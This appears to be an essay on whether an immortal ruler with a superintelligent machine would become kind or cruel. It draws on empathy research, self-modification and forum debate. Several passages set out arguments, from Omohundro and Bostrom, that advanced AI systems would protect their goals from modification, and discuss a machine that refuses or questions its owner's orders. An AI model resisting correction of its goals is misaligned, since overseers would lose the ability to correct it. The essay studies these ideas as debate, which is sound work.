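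There are probably some sadists who want only a thrill and others who want their victims to suffer. *Evil pleasure*, a philosophy paper, describes a sadist as someone who gets satisfaction from other people's pain, and an artificial thrill might be enough for such a person. *Understanding Sadism* uses a broader definition that includes people who want someone to suffer because "they deserve it", whether or not they enjoy it. Wireheading would not give these people what they want. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadism* reports on psychologists who argue that sadists find cruelty exciting and look for chances to inflict it. In one of their experiments, people who scored high on sadism were willing to do a boring task to earn the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. Like the rats' lever-pressing, this shows that they wanted something. It doesn't show whether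 they wanted the opponent's discomfort or only the thrill.

The difference makes the deliberate version of the Genghis example less likely than it looks. If Genghis cares only about the thrill, he has no reason to keep his subjects in misery after he withdraws, because he won't be there to enjoy it. If he wants them to suffer for its own sake, he has a reason to leave the order in place, but private pleasure can't replace their suffering, and he may prefer to stay and watch. He would have to want both their misery and his own bliss, and trust the machine to keep them miserable. Some people are like this. A man can write a spiteful will and then go on holiday. The accidental version requires much less. Genghis might order the misery in his third year to frighten a rebellious province, try the electrodes in his fifth, and never get round to cancelling the order.

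## The ruler who removes their own empathy

Genghis could also stay awake for the whole million years and never grow kinder if he altered his own mind early enough. The critic who came up with the wireheading example gave a second one, in which a ruler edits his brain to remove all empathy, perhaps because he considers it a weakness at the time. The critic said the ruler then has no incentive to put it back.

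Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. At some point in a long reign, the ruler comes to see empathy as a weakness.
2. He has the power to remove it, and does.
3. Without empathy, he is no longer kind.
4. Nothing left in him wants empathy back.
5. So he never restores it, and he rules without kindness from then on.

The critic's argument only requires the ruler to remove his empathy on one bad day in a very long reign. Unlike the wireheaded ruler, this one still talks to people, learns about them and gets bored, all of which the optimist was counting on. But learning about people can't make a ruler fonder of them if he has removed his capacity for fondness. The optimist had made an exception for rulers who altered their own minds this much, but he asked why anyone would want to cut out part of their humanity, and said he didn't want to.

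### Whether kindness needs empathy

The critic probably used "empathy" loosely, to mean every way one person cares about another. Someone who lost only the narrower kind of empathy, the ability to feel what others feel, could still be kind, like the night nurse who feels none of the patient's dread.

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in his 2016 book *Against Empathy* that kindness would be better off without empathy. In *Empathy and Its Discontents*, Bloom (2017) grants that empathy can move people to help, but objects that it is narrow, biased and insensitive to numbers, and that it can lead to exhaustion and even cruelty. He thinks compassion is a better guide. One of his examples of empathy going wrong is "Baby Jessica", a child trapped in a well, whose story people around the world followed on television. Donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars while ignoring countless others who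 were suffering. Mencius used a similar example, a child about to fall into a well, to show where goodness begins.

In *Empathy Is a Moral Force*, Jamil Zaki takes this criticism seriously but defends empathy because he thinks it brings benefits that other kinds of moral action do not. If Bloom is right, though, a well-meaning ruler with eight billion subjects might remove their own empathy to treat everyone more fairly.

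Some evidence suggests that feeling what other people feel is distinct from caring about them. Jordan, Amir and Bloom (2016), in *Are empathy and concern psychologically distinct?*, wrote a questionnaire about how readily people catch other people's feelings and compared the answers with a measure of concern for others. The two formed separate clusters. People with more concern behaved more generously, but those with more empathy were either no more generous or less so. However, *Is Empathic Contagion Helpful or Harmful?* tested the questionnaire on 389 adults and found that its questions did not group together as Jordan and colleagues had proposed, so it may not measure a single thing called empathy.

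Klimecki-Lenz et al. (2014), in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, tried to change empathy and compassion separately. They gave a group of women a course in sharing other people's feelings, followed by a course in compassion, and showed them videos of people suffering. After the empathy course, the videos made the women feel worse. The compassion course reversed this effect, increased their positive feelings, and raised activity in a different network of brain regions.

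This experiment was small. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that 25 women took these courses and 28 others took memory courses, and that the researchers did not assign them at random. Each course lasted six hours, plus practice at home, and women who practised more did not show larger effects. The 25 women all took the empathy course first, so it is hard to know what compassion training would have done alone.

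All these people still had their empathy, so the studies can't show what would happen to someone who lost it. Perhaps concern grows out of empathy in childhood and later survives without it, as a man who learned French from his grandmother still speaks it after she dies. Or perhaps concern depends on regularly feeling other people's pain, and would fade over a few centuries without it.

A sense of duty might keep the ruler helping people even then. In 1785, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant imagined a man who had always enjoyed helping others until his own grief deadened his sympathy. The man goes on helping because he believes he should, and Kant thought that this gave his actions moral worth. He helps people either way, but he is still kind in the sense used here only if he cares about them and not just about doing his duty.

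The third step is therefore doubtful for a *shallow* edit, which removes only the sharing of feelings and could leave the ruler calmer and still kind. It is true of a *deep* edit, which ends kindness by also removing the concern for others that kindness consists of.

### People with little empathy or concern

The nearest human example of the deep edit is psychopathy. Psychopaths often understand other people well enough to manipulate them. They can usually say what is right and wrong, and they know that their victims suffer, but this knowledge does little to stop them. This makes it less likely that a ruler who lost all concern for others would still treat them well because he understood them.

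Psychopaths may have more capacity for empathy than they use. In 2013, the neuroscientist Christian Keysers and his colleagues showed videos of hands touching, hitting and rejecting one another to 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people. The offenders' brains responded less in regions that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel with the people in the videos, the difference became much smaller. So these offenders could apparently respond much as others do but didn't unless asked, and nobody is in a position to ask a ruler, except perhaps the machine.

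People disagree about whether anyone completely lacks concern for others. In the discussion of Putin, Habryka said he kept being disappointed by the evidence for people who are wholly indifferent to others' suffering, and suspected that researchers wanted to find monsters. He expected psychopathy to vary by degree, as most things in biology do. He accepted that some people probably have no concern for *some* others, but not that anyone has none for everybody. One commenter answered that even a trait that varies by degree has extreme cases, such as the adults who blackmail children online into hurting themselves and tell one another how much they enjoy it. Another pointed out that the scale runs from compassion through indifference to pleasure in other people's pain, so it isn't reassuring that people vary by degree.

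If Habryka is right, psychopaths are a rather mild model of the edited ruler. A psychopath who is fond of his brother might spare his brother's town. A ruler with a good enough machine for editing minds could remove all of their fondness for others, which nobody has ever been born entirely without.

Removing empathy might be harder than the critic's word "uninstall" suggests, because empathy doesn't seem to depend on a single part of the brain. Researchers often link psychopathy to the amygdala, a small region deep in the brain that helps people recognise fear. But *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* reports that 20 people with such damage were still willing to empathise. A clumsy edit might therefore leave much of a ruler's empathy intact, though a superintelligent machine would probably make a more skilful one.

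### Whether anyone would do it

The deep edit would probably horrify most people. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. Participants were much less willing to change traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the ranking of 19 traits, from reflexes, the least fundamental, up to empathy and then kindness, the most fundamental. The most common reason participants gave for refusing such a pill was wanting to stay authentic.

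They were refusing *more* of a good trait, and would presumably object even more strongly to losing it. But when advertisements described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to change only their less important traits. A ruler who thinks of himself as a hard man held back by sentiment could describe removing his empathy in the same way, and his courtiers would probably agree with him.

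People are also less attached to their personalities than these refusals suggest. Hudson et al. (2018) report that about 85 to 95 per cent of people say in questionnaires that they want to change their personality traits. Good Medicine (2015), a health website, reports that in Hudson and Roberts's *Goals to change personality traits* (2014), over 87 per cent of participants wanted to be more extraverted and over 97 per cent more conscientious. These were the lowest and highest figures, so the great majority presumably also wanted to be more agreeable. Participants tended to want more of a trait if their daily behaviour showed less of it. Nearly everyone wanted to move in the direction that most people admire, which is the opposite of what the critic's ruler does. But becoming more agreeable also helps people keep their friends and jobs, and a ruler with unlimited power doesn't need that help.

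People's choices about what to feel are less reassuring than their wishes about what kind of person to be. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two decks of photographs of strangers. In the first experiment, the strangers were child refugees. For one deck, participants had to try to feel what the child felt and write a sentence about it. For the other, they only had to describe the child's age and gender. Across 11 experiments with 1,204 people, participants chose the empathy deck about 36 per cent of the time. The odds of choosing it fell by about 2 per cent with each further card, which over 40 cards would cut them to less than half their starting value.

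People avoided sharing the feelings of smiling strangers about as often as those of sad ones, so they weren't only avoiding being upset by sad pictures. They found empathy tiring and thought they were bad at it. When the researchers told some participants they were better at it than 95 per cent of people, those participants stopped avoiding it.

Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* describes later experiments by Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht. People avoided feeling compassion for strangers even more than they avoided empathy, but they were more willing to feel compassion for people they loved.

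| What participants could choose instead of describing a stranger | How often they chose it |
|---|---|
| Empathy, average of Cameron and colleagues' 11 experiments | 36% |
| Empathy, after hearing that they were average at it (two experiments) | 22% and 33% |
| Empathy, after hearing that they were very good at it (two experiments) | 48% and 51% |
| Compassion, in Scheffer's experiments | 25% and 21% |

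The photographs came without a story, and participants had no chance to help anyone, so perhaps they saw little point in feeling anything. In one extra experiment, Cameron and colleagues described events in people's lives, and participants chose empathy more often than not. The effort explanation is also uncertain. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, a smaller study that included patients with brain damage, found no significant link between how hard people found empathy and how often they chose it.

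Zaki's account of empathy as "motivated" offers an explanation for why people can rank kindness as the core of who they are and still avoid the feelings that go with it. According to *Empathy at the Gates*, empathy isn't only a reflex, because people approach or avoid it depending on what they expect to gain or lose by feeling it. A woman who rightly thinks of herself as kind may still change the channel when a charity advertisement comes on. She values being kind all year round, but this evening she is tired and the advertisement would upset her. She might welcome a button that made it upset her less, even though she would be insulted by an offer to remove her kindness.

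A ruler has that button, and might ask the machine to reduce his empathy slightly before each hard decision without ever deciding to delete it. Suppose, for example, that he reduces it by a tenth each time and never restores it. After twenty decisions, he has about 12 per cent of it left. This seems a much likelier route than the critic's single edit, because the ruler never has to reject a trait that he thinks makes him who he is. But it starts with the shallow edit, and would end his kindness only if his concern for people faded too.

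Rulers also differ in how much they would object to the deep edit. A ruler who loves his daughter has a strong reason to refuse a change that would make him stop caring what happens to her. If he has never cared much about anybody, he and his subjects would hardly notice the difference. The deep edit does the most harm when a ruler is kind and resents it, for example during a war, when he pities the enemy's children too much to give an order he thinks necessary.

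### What might bring it back

After a shallow edit, the fourth step is false. The ruler still wants his subjects to do well, so if he found he had begun to misjudge what hurt them, he would have a strong reason to restore what he had removed. After a deep edit, he would need a reason to restore it that didn't depend on caring about anyone, and he would judge each reason by what he still valued.

Curiosity may be the ruler's best reason to restore his empathy. He remembers that he once wept at a friend's funeral, and might wonder why. With a safe machine, he could bring his empathy back for an afternoon to find out. But he would also start to feel sorry for everyone he had hurt since removing it. The longer he waited, the more this would hurt, and after ten thousand years of cruelty he might find it unbearable and end the experiment within a minute. He could ask the machine to spare him the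 guilt, but he might need that guilt to change his ways.

A bored ruler would look for something new, and without concern for others he would probably enjoy many old pleasures less, including most novels. He might try restoring his empathy, but the machine could offer him many other new things, and he could also remove his boredom the same way he removed his empathy. Boredom is therefore a fairly weak reason for him to become empathetic again in any one century, but it might matter over thousands of centuries.

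A wish for company, if it survived the edit, could give the ruler a stronger reason to restore his empathy. In *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction*, lonely people chose to empathise more often than others did. They didn't find it any easier, but they felt more supported by the people they empathised with. A lonely ruler might restore his empathy to feel that support. But he could also order companions who supported him whatever he felt, and even if he wanted empathy back, he might want it only for the few people he spent time with.

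Reputation gives anyone who has equals a strong reason to keep their empathy. A callous king finds it harder to make alliances, because other kings expect him to betray them. The ruler in the thought experiment has no equals, so he doesn't need a good reputation. If he thought he might one day meet a civilisation as powerful as his own, he would have some reason to appear trustworthy, but he might be able to fake that well enough without empathy.

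The ruler might also keep a promise he made before the edit, such as telling his wife that he would restore his empathy when the war was over. After the edit, he would no longer mind disappointing her, so only his pride in keeping his word would hold him to it. For some people, that pride is very strong and has little to do with kindness. Others would decide that they had made the promise when they were weaker, and break it. If he had also told the machine to restore his empathy whatever he said later, his motives after the edit wouldn't matter.

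None of these reasons is reliable, but the critic's claim that the ruler would have no incentive at all to restore empathy seems too strong. As with rulers who drift both ways, the outcome over a million years depends on how the chance of restoring empathy compares with the chance of removing it. But a ruler with a one in 100 chance of restoring it each century would go without it for about 10,000 years on average, much longer than his subjects would live unless he had made them immortal too.

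A mind generally resists changes that would defeat what it now wants, so the ruler would tend to keep whatever values he has after removing his empathy. The five reasons could overcome this tendency only if he still wanted something that empathy would give him.

### Raising compassion instead

The same machine could make the ruler kinder. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that people should look for ways to make themselves more altruistic and just, including drugs or genetic changes if safe ones exist. They think human morality developed in small groups, where people cared mainly about relatives and neighbours, and is inadequate now that a few people with modern weapons could kill millions. Their proposal is about people in general, but their reasoning applies most strongly to the ruler, who could kill everyone.

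Present methods of changing one's own traits are weak. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* tested training through an app and found that participants' reported compassion for others rose by about 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. In the two 16-week experiments in *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), people who wanted more of a trait tended to report gaining some. Empathy may also be easier to lower than to raise. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) found that short exercises could lower it but not raise it. These are limits of exercises that people do on their phones, and a machine that could rewrite a brain would probably not have them.

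Some people dislike such a shortcut. In *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) asked 293 Americans about a 13-year-old bully who could enter a programme to increase his empathy, using either a daily pill or a video game. They concluded that the means mattered morally to people. A ruler with the same scruple could ask the machine for a patient teacher instead of an operation.

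The critic's argument also works in reverse. A ruler who raised his compassion in a moment of shame would then care more about other people, so he would have less reason to lower it again. He would also have a better reason than the callous ruler to stay as he was. The critic's example therefore shows that a ruler can get stuck, but not that he is more likely to get stuck in callousness than in compassion.

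The ruler's first edit to his own character would depend a good deal on who he was. Far more people say they want to be more agreeable than would give up their kindness, so a ruler chosen by lottery might well start by making himself more agreeable. But a man who had spent thirty years fighting his way to the top might think he was already compassionate enough.

Too much compassion could also be dangerous. A ruler who couldn't bear anyone's suffering might forbid mountaineering, or conclude, like the negative utilitarian, that a world with no one in it was best. He could guard against this by raising his compassion a little, then waiting a century and asking people how their lives were going before he raised it again. But his added compassion would make it painful to wait while anyone was still suffering, so he might act before the century was over.

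## Irreversible choices and safeguards against them

A ruler who raises his compassion a little and then waits a century can still change course if he dislikes the result, but some choices can't be undone. The critic who gave the example of the racist ruler thought that most rulers would do something evil, rash or unwise at the start, and that one such act would probably end any chance of slow improvement.

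### Ways to leave the path early

The critic supported this with a list of things a new ruler might do. He didn't sort them by whether the ruler could undo them. That distinction matters because a single act is decisive only if nobody can reverse it.

| What the ruler does | Whether anyone could undo it |
|---|---|
| Becomes something inhuman, on purpose or through a botched change to the mind | Only if the new mind wants to, or the machine kept a copy of the old one |
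| Alters their own mind slightly so that their values can't change | Only if the change leaves an exception |
| Falls into habits or company that never challenge them | Yes, at any time |
| Puts everyone else under a harsh regime and forgets about them | Yes, while those people or their descendants survive |
| Takes everyone else apart for raw materials | Probably not |

A more exotic item on the list had the ruler trade this universe away in return for living forever in another.

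The critic worried about careless rulers as well as cruel ones. In one of his examples, the ruler feels that something should be done about the rest of humanity, drafts some legislation, thinks it looks all right, approves it and moves on. He thought people in power often decide the fate of millions this way today. He expected an average person to start with fixed ideas about who the villains are and how society should work, and not to want the machine to question those ideas. Such a person could ask the machine to make them more responsible, but making that request already takes a lot of responsibility.

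The optimist accepted that something terrible could happen early on, but asked why it would be permanent. To imprison everyone and never reconsider, a ruler would have to build an escape-proof cage and then turn himself into a sort of zombie, and the optimist couldn't see why anyone would want that. He wasn't sure that even Stalin would have taken everyone apart for raw materials.

The optimist has a stronger case about the harsh regime than about the raw materials because the ruler can still release people who are alive, as with the racist court's enclosure. But a regime that lasts three hundred years can be reversed only for humanity as a whole, not for the roughly twelve generations who would have lived and died under it.

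### Why a ruler would protect the values they already have

Any capable agent arguably has a reason to do something like freezing its values. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his talk on the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent would have refused to listen if it had foreseen that it would end up destroying the books it loved.

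An agent is more likely to achieve what it wants now if it still wants the same thing later, so it has a reason to keep its goals from changing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It applies only to things the agent wants for their own sake. A woman who wants to cure her son will happily switch medicines, but she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring whether he recovered.

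The argument applies equally to kind and cruel values. A kind ruler who considers becoming indifferent to children refuses because he can see that the children would suffer. The ruler who hates Bob keeps his hatred because Bob would suffer less without it. Neither has made a mistake by his own standards. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains that an agent considering a change to its goal still has the old goal and judges the change by it.

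There are exceptions, but unlimited power removes several of them. Bostrom points out that an agent might change its goals so that partners will trust it, or because others want it to, but the ruler has no partners and doesn't need to please anybody. An agent might also drop a goal to save memory, but a ruler with a planet's resources would hardly need to. The remaining exception is an agent that wants to have different goals, such as Bostrom's example of someone who wants to become motivated by compassion. A cruel ruler would fit this description if he were ashamed of his cruelty, but not if he were proud of it.

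People also seem less protective of their values than the argument predicts. Bostrom notes that we often let our values drift, and that someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows mathematically when an agent's ability to change itself is harmless. The agent must foresee what the change will do to it and judge the future by its present goals. People often do neither. For example, a man who takes a job at a ruthless firm may not foresee what ten years there will do to him.

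### Whether it is irrational to give up a goal

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a summary of a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, Rhyss (2025) argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational. While the agent has the goal, it can do everything the goal requires. Once it has dropped the goal, it no longer has a reason to pursue it. So it never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time.

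In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic answered with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight and leave the wall unfinished unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic thought that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and chooses not to do something necessary for getting one.

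The critic seems right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, and not just to paint it while the mood lasts. In the same discussion, Rhyss granted that there could be other reasons to expect an agent to keep its goals, and said the argument was only about whether rationality requires it. Those other reasons matter more for the ruler. A mother refuses the pill that would end her love for her son because she loves him, whether or not rationality requires her to refuse.

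### Small errors that grow

Even a ruler who wants to keep his values could lose them by making slightly poor decisions. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that can rewrite themselves but aren't perfectly rational. In its model, an agent can gain between 0 and 1 unit of value at each step, and it gives each step γ times the weight of the step before, where γ is less than 1. If each choice may fall short of the best one by a small amount, ε, then after *t* steps the most value the agent could be losing is the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ). The second quantity is everything it could have gained from then on.

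For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. The agent could lose at most 0.01 units out of 100 at the start, but after about 920 steps it could lose all 100. A disaster 920 steps away has only about a ten-thousandth of the weight of a disaster today, so a change that leads to it looks like a tiny mistake when the agent makes it.

This is the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every such agent would do this badly. They also assume that nobody outside can correct the agent. Agents that always chose the option they judged best did not get worse over time in this way, even if their beliefs or values were slightly wrong. The danger also grows more slowly for an agent that cares more about the distant future. An impatient ruler who makes careless changes to his own mind is therefore at greater risk than a patient one who is somewhat misinformed.

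### Freezing one's values

A ruler who knew all this might decide to freeze his values. Several people in the forum discussions thought this would be strange and that most rulers wouldn't do it. One of them expected even callous rulers to want the freedom to keep thinking new thoughts, some of which might lead them to care about others. The May 2026 writer replied that religious people might freeze their values so that they never lost their faith.

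The critic who raised the example of the racist ruler said he would want to freeze some of his own values. He cares about human flourishing and doesn't want to be argued out of it, so he wouldn't ask a superintelligent machine to look for reasons to pursue something else. He would still let the machine correct his ideas about what flourishing consists of. The optimist thought the critic was confused, because any version of flourishing that didn't horrify him once he understood it better would have to leave people's minds open to change.

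Their disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since wanting people to flourish leaves many questions open. Freezing a detailed code would be more dangerous than freezing only that wish, which would still let a ruler change his mind about marriage, religion or how to run a school. The May writer gave the example of an ancient Roman, who ought to leave himself the option of abolishing slavery even if the idea seemed odd to him at first. But a Roman who saw nothing wrong with slavery wouldn't know to leave that option open.

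If freezing works, it can also make kindness permanent. One participant in a related discussion expected a fairly good person to guard against becoming someone their present self would find horrifying. The critic agreed that such a ruler would probably do fine if they were careful enough not to lose control of the machine or drive themselves mad.

### The murder pill

A ruler can guard against any change he would find horrifying and still reach it by small steps, none of which horrifies him. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with a story in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, first published on LessWrong (Alexander, 2012). Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die.

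Gandhi is then offered a million dollars to take a different pill, which makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. A man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anyone, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. Suppose he is willing to take five of these pills but no more. After the fifth, the man deciding about the sixth has only 95 per cent of the original Gandhi's reluctance and would be comfortable with 90. At 90 he is comfortable with 85, and he eventually kills everyone he meets.

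Wanting to preserve his goals doesn't stop Gandhi from taking the pills, because each one gives him enough of what he wants now to make up for a small change in what he will want later. Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit himself in advance by giving his most precious possessions to a friend and telling the friend to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. A commenter suggested that Gandhi could also treat the whole series of pills as one decision. If he can see that each later self will reason as he does, he can conclude that taking the first pill will lead to taking them all.

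Even without a million-dollar bribe, a ruler would face many similar trades, such as dulling his empathy a little before each hard decision. He also has no friend who can hold him to a promise, unless the machine can enforce the promise and he can't override it.

A series of small changes can also make a ruler kinder. A cruel ruler who would refuse to become a saint might agree to become 1 per cent gentler if that made his dinner guests better company. Whether small changes make rulers better or worse depends on whether they more often have something to gain from becoming kinder or crueller.

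### Two competing rates

A simple model describes cases like the racist court's enclosure, which could be opened or cleared away first. Suppose a ruler becomes permanently kind at rate *a* and fails irreversibly at rate *b*. Whichever happens first decides the outcome, so the chance of ending up kind is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If permanent kindness arrives on average once in 1,000 years and irreversible failure once in 100 years, the chance of kindness is about 9 per cent. These rates are illustrative, because nobody can measure the real ones. In this model, a longer life doesn't improve the odds. One or the other happens after 91 years on average, and the chance that neither has happened after 1,000 years is about 1 in 60,000, so the remaining 999,000 years of a million-year life make almost no difference.

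Making failure rarer helps much more. The table keeps the rate of becoming kind at once in 1,000 years.

| Average wait for an irreversible failure | Chance of ending up kind |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 91% |
| 100,000 years | 99% |

The model assumes that a ruler who becomes kind stays kind for ever, which favours the optimist in this respect. If kindness is only an attractor, the ruler can still leave it, and even a small risk of irreversible failure adds up. At 0.1 per cent per century, the chance of avoiding failure throughout a million-year reign (10,000 centuries) is about e^−10, or 1 in 22,000.

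A long life therefore helps only if the risk of an irreversible mistake falls toward zero. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent per century and halved every thousand years, the total risk would be no more than about 2 per cent, however long the ruler lived. The risk might well fall this way if a ruler learned from near misses and kept adding precautions. But if the critic is right, most of the risk comes in the first few weeks, before there are any precautions. If 60 per cent of rulers ruined everything in their first month, at most 40 per cent could end up kind, even if the risk then disappeared.

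### A machine that refuses

The optimist expected the machine itself to prevent many of these failures. He had in mind a "corrigible" AI, meaning one that lets people correct it. In his view, such a machine should also help its owner to notice and correct the owner's own mistakes. He thought it should definitely not just go ahead with an order if:

1. the order would have irreversible consequences;
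2. the ruler doesn't know about these consequences or doesn't understand them;
3. they would leave the ruler unable to notice or correct the change;
4. a ruler who did understand would very much want to refuse, or at least to think much longer.

This would probably stop a ruler from wireheading himself by accident, since he wouldn't know he was about to lose interest in everything else. It would also catch many botched attempts to redesign his mind. It might not stop a ruler who wanted to remove his empathy, because he might understand exactly what he was giving up and still want to do it.

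The conditions would do even less for everyone else. They protect the ruler from his own mistakes, so they protect his subjects only when hurting them is one of those mistakes. A ruler who orders the machine to kill a million people could meet the conditions, because he may know that death is irreversible and would still be able to notice what he had done.

The critic also objected that it is unclear what such a machine should obey. It could follow the ruler's impulses, or the order he would give after thinking for five minutes, or for five days. It could first teach him to be wiser, but the result might depend on which lessons it chose. A machine that avoided anything that might influence the ruler's values would never act, and one that pursued its own idea of what was good for him wouldn't be obedient. That left a tool that does what its owner knowingly asks, which an unwise owner could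 use unwisely.

The optimist thought it would be better for the machine to help the ruler finish thinking problems through, since people often start and then give up. If the ruler wondered one evening whether his prisons were just, he would normally fall asleep before he reached an answer, but the machine could gather the facts and remind him in the morning. This seems better than a mere tool, and it doesn't require the machine to choose the ruler's values for him. But it only works if the ruler starts to wonder and wants to continue.

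### Trials, rollbacks and vetoes

A ruler could also protect himself by trying out changes before making them permanent. A commenter on the May 2026 post proposed confining the altered version of himself for a while and then restoring the original. The original would read a record of what the altered version had thought and felt, then decide whether to make the change again.

The May writer pointed out that such trials have to catch two kinds of disaster. One is a sudden error, such as a change that sounded sensible but has a horrible side effect. This soon becomes obvious, so the ruler should keep trials short and check constantly to limit the damage the altered version can do. The other is slow drift, as with Gandhi's pills, where each change is harmless but a million of them produce a psychopath who is happy with the result. Each step would pass a short trial, and only a long one gives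 the drift time to add up to something the original version would notice.

A ruler could use both kinds at once, checking each change after a day and the combined result after a century. It also matters which earlier self does the checking. Suppose each change makes the ruler 1 per cent less kind, and the judge rejects anyone more than 5 per cent less kind than himself. The original ruler would object at the sixth change, but if the judge were always the version from just before the latest change, he would never object.

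This is a reason to keep a copy of the original self with a veto. The May writer suggested a similar safeguard, requiring his future self to persuade his present self before removing any limits. He admitted that this was dangerous too, because an evil future self might be much cleverer and win the argument. The original could also be the worse of the two. If Genghis Khan softened after 300 years, the copy from his first year might be disgusted and veto the change.

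The writer also described a narrower safeguard that wouldn't judge his future self's character. If the universe filled with paperclips or torture chambers, the machine would restore his present mind and let him work out what had gone wrong. Another commenter thought this would probably not stop anyone from becoming a better person. That seems right, since becoming kinder wouldn't trigger the safeguard. But a ruler who wanted torture chambers would be unlikely to choose them as a trigger.

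None of these methods can undo a death. If a ruler altered his mind as a trial, kept his power and destroyed a city, he could restore his old mind but not the city. The altered version should therefore have no power until the trial is over, and someone still sane has to insist on that before the alteration.

### An adviser who supplies the kindness

With a good enough adviser, even a careless ruler might avoid most of these disasters. But the critic was suspicious of stories in which an obedient machine gently questions every bad order, and its questions always happen to make the ruler realise he wanted to do good all along. In such a story, the kindness comes from the machine. If a saint and a sadist each spent a century with the same adviser and both ended up running hospitals, we would learn much more about the adviser than about human nature.

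An adviser could be useful without steering, for example by accurately reporting how many people a law would starve and letting the ruler decide whether that matters. But the line between informing and steering is hard to draw, because someone has to choose which facts to mention first. One test might be whether the adviser would help a ruler question his kind impulses as readily as his cruel ones. Such an adviser would be neutral, but it would sometimes talk a ruler out of showing mercy.

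The ruler can also tell the adviser to be quiet. The critic said he would do this himself if the machine kept asking whether he should want people to flourish, and a ruler who hated some group could do the same when it asked about them. The machine's makers could prevent this by building an adviser that nobody can silence, but the ruler's power would then be limited, and everyone else's fate would depend partly on the makers' character.
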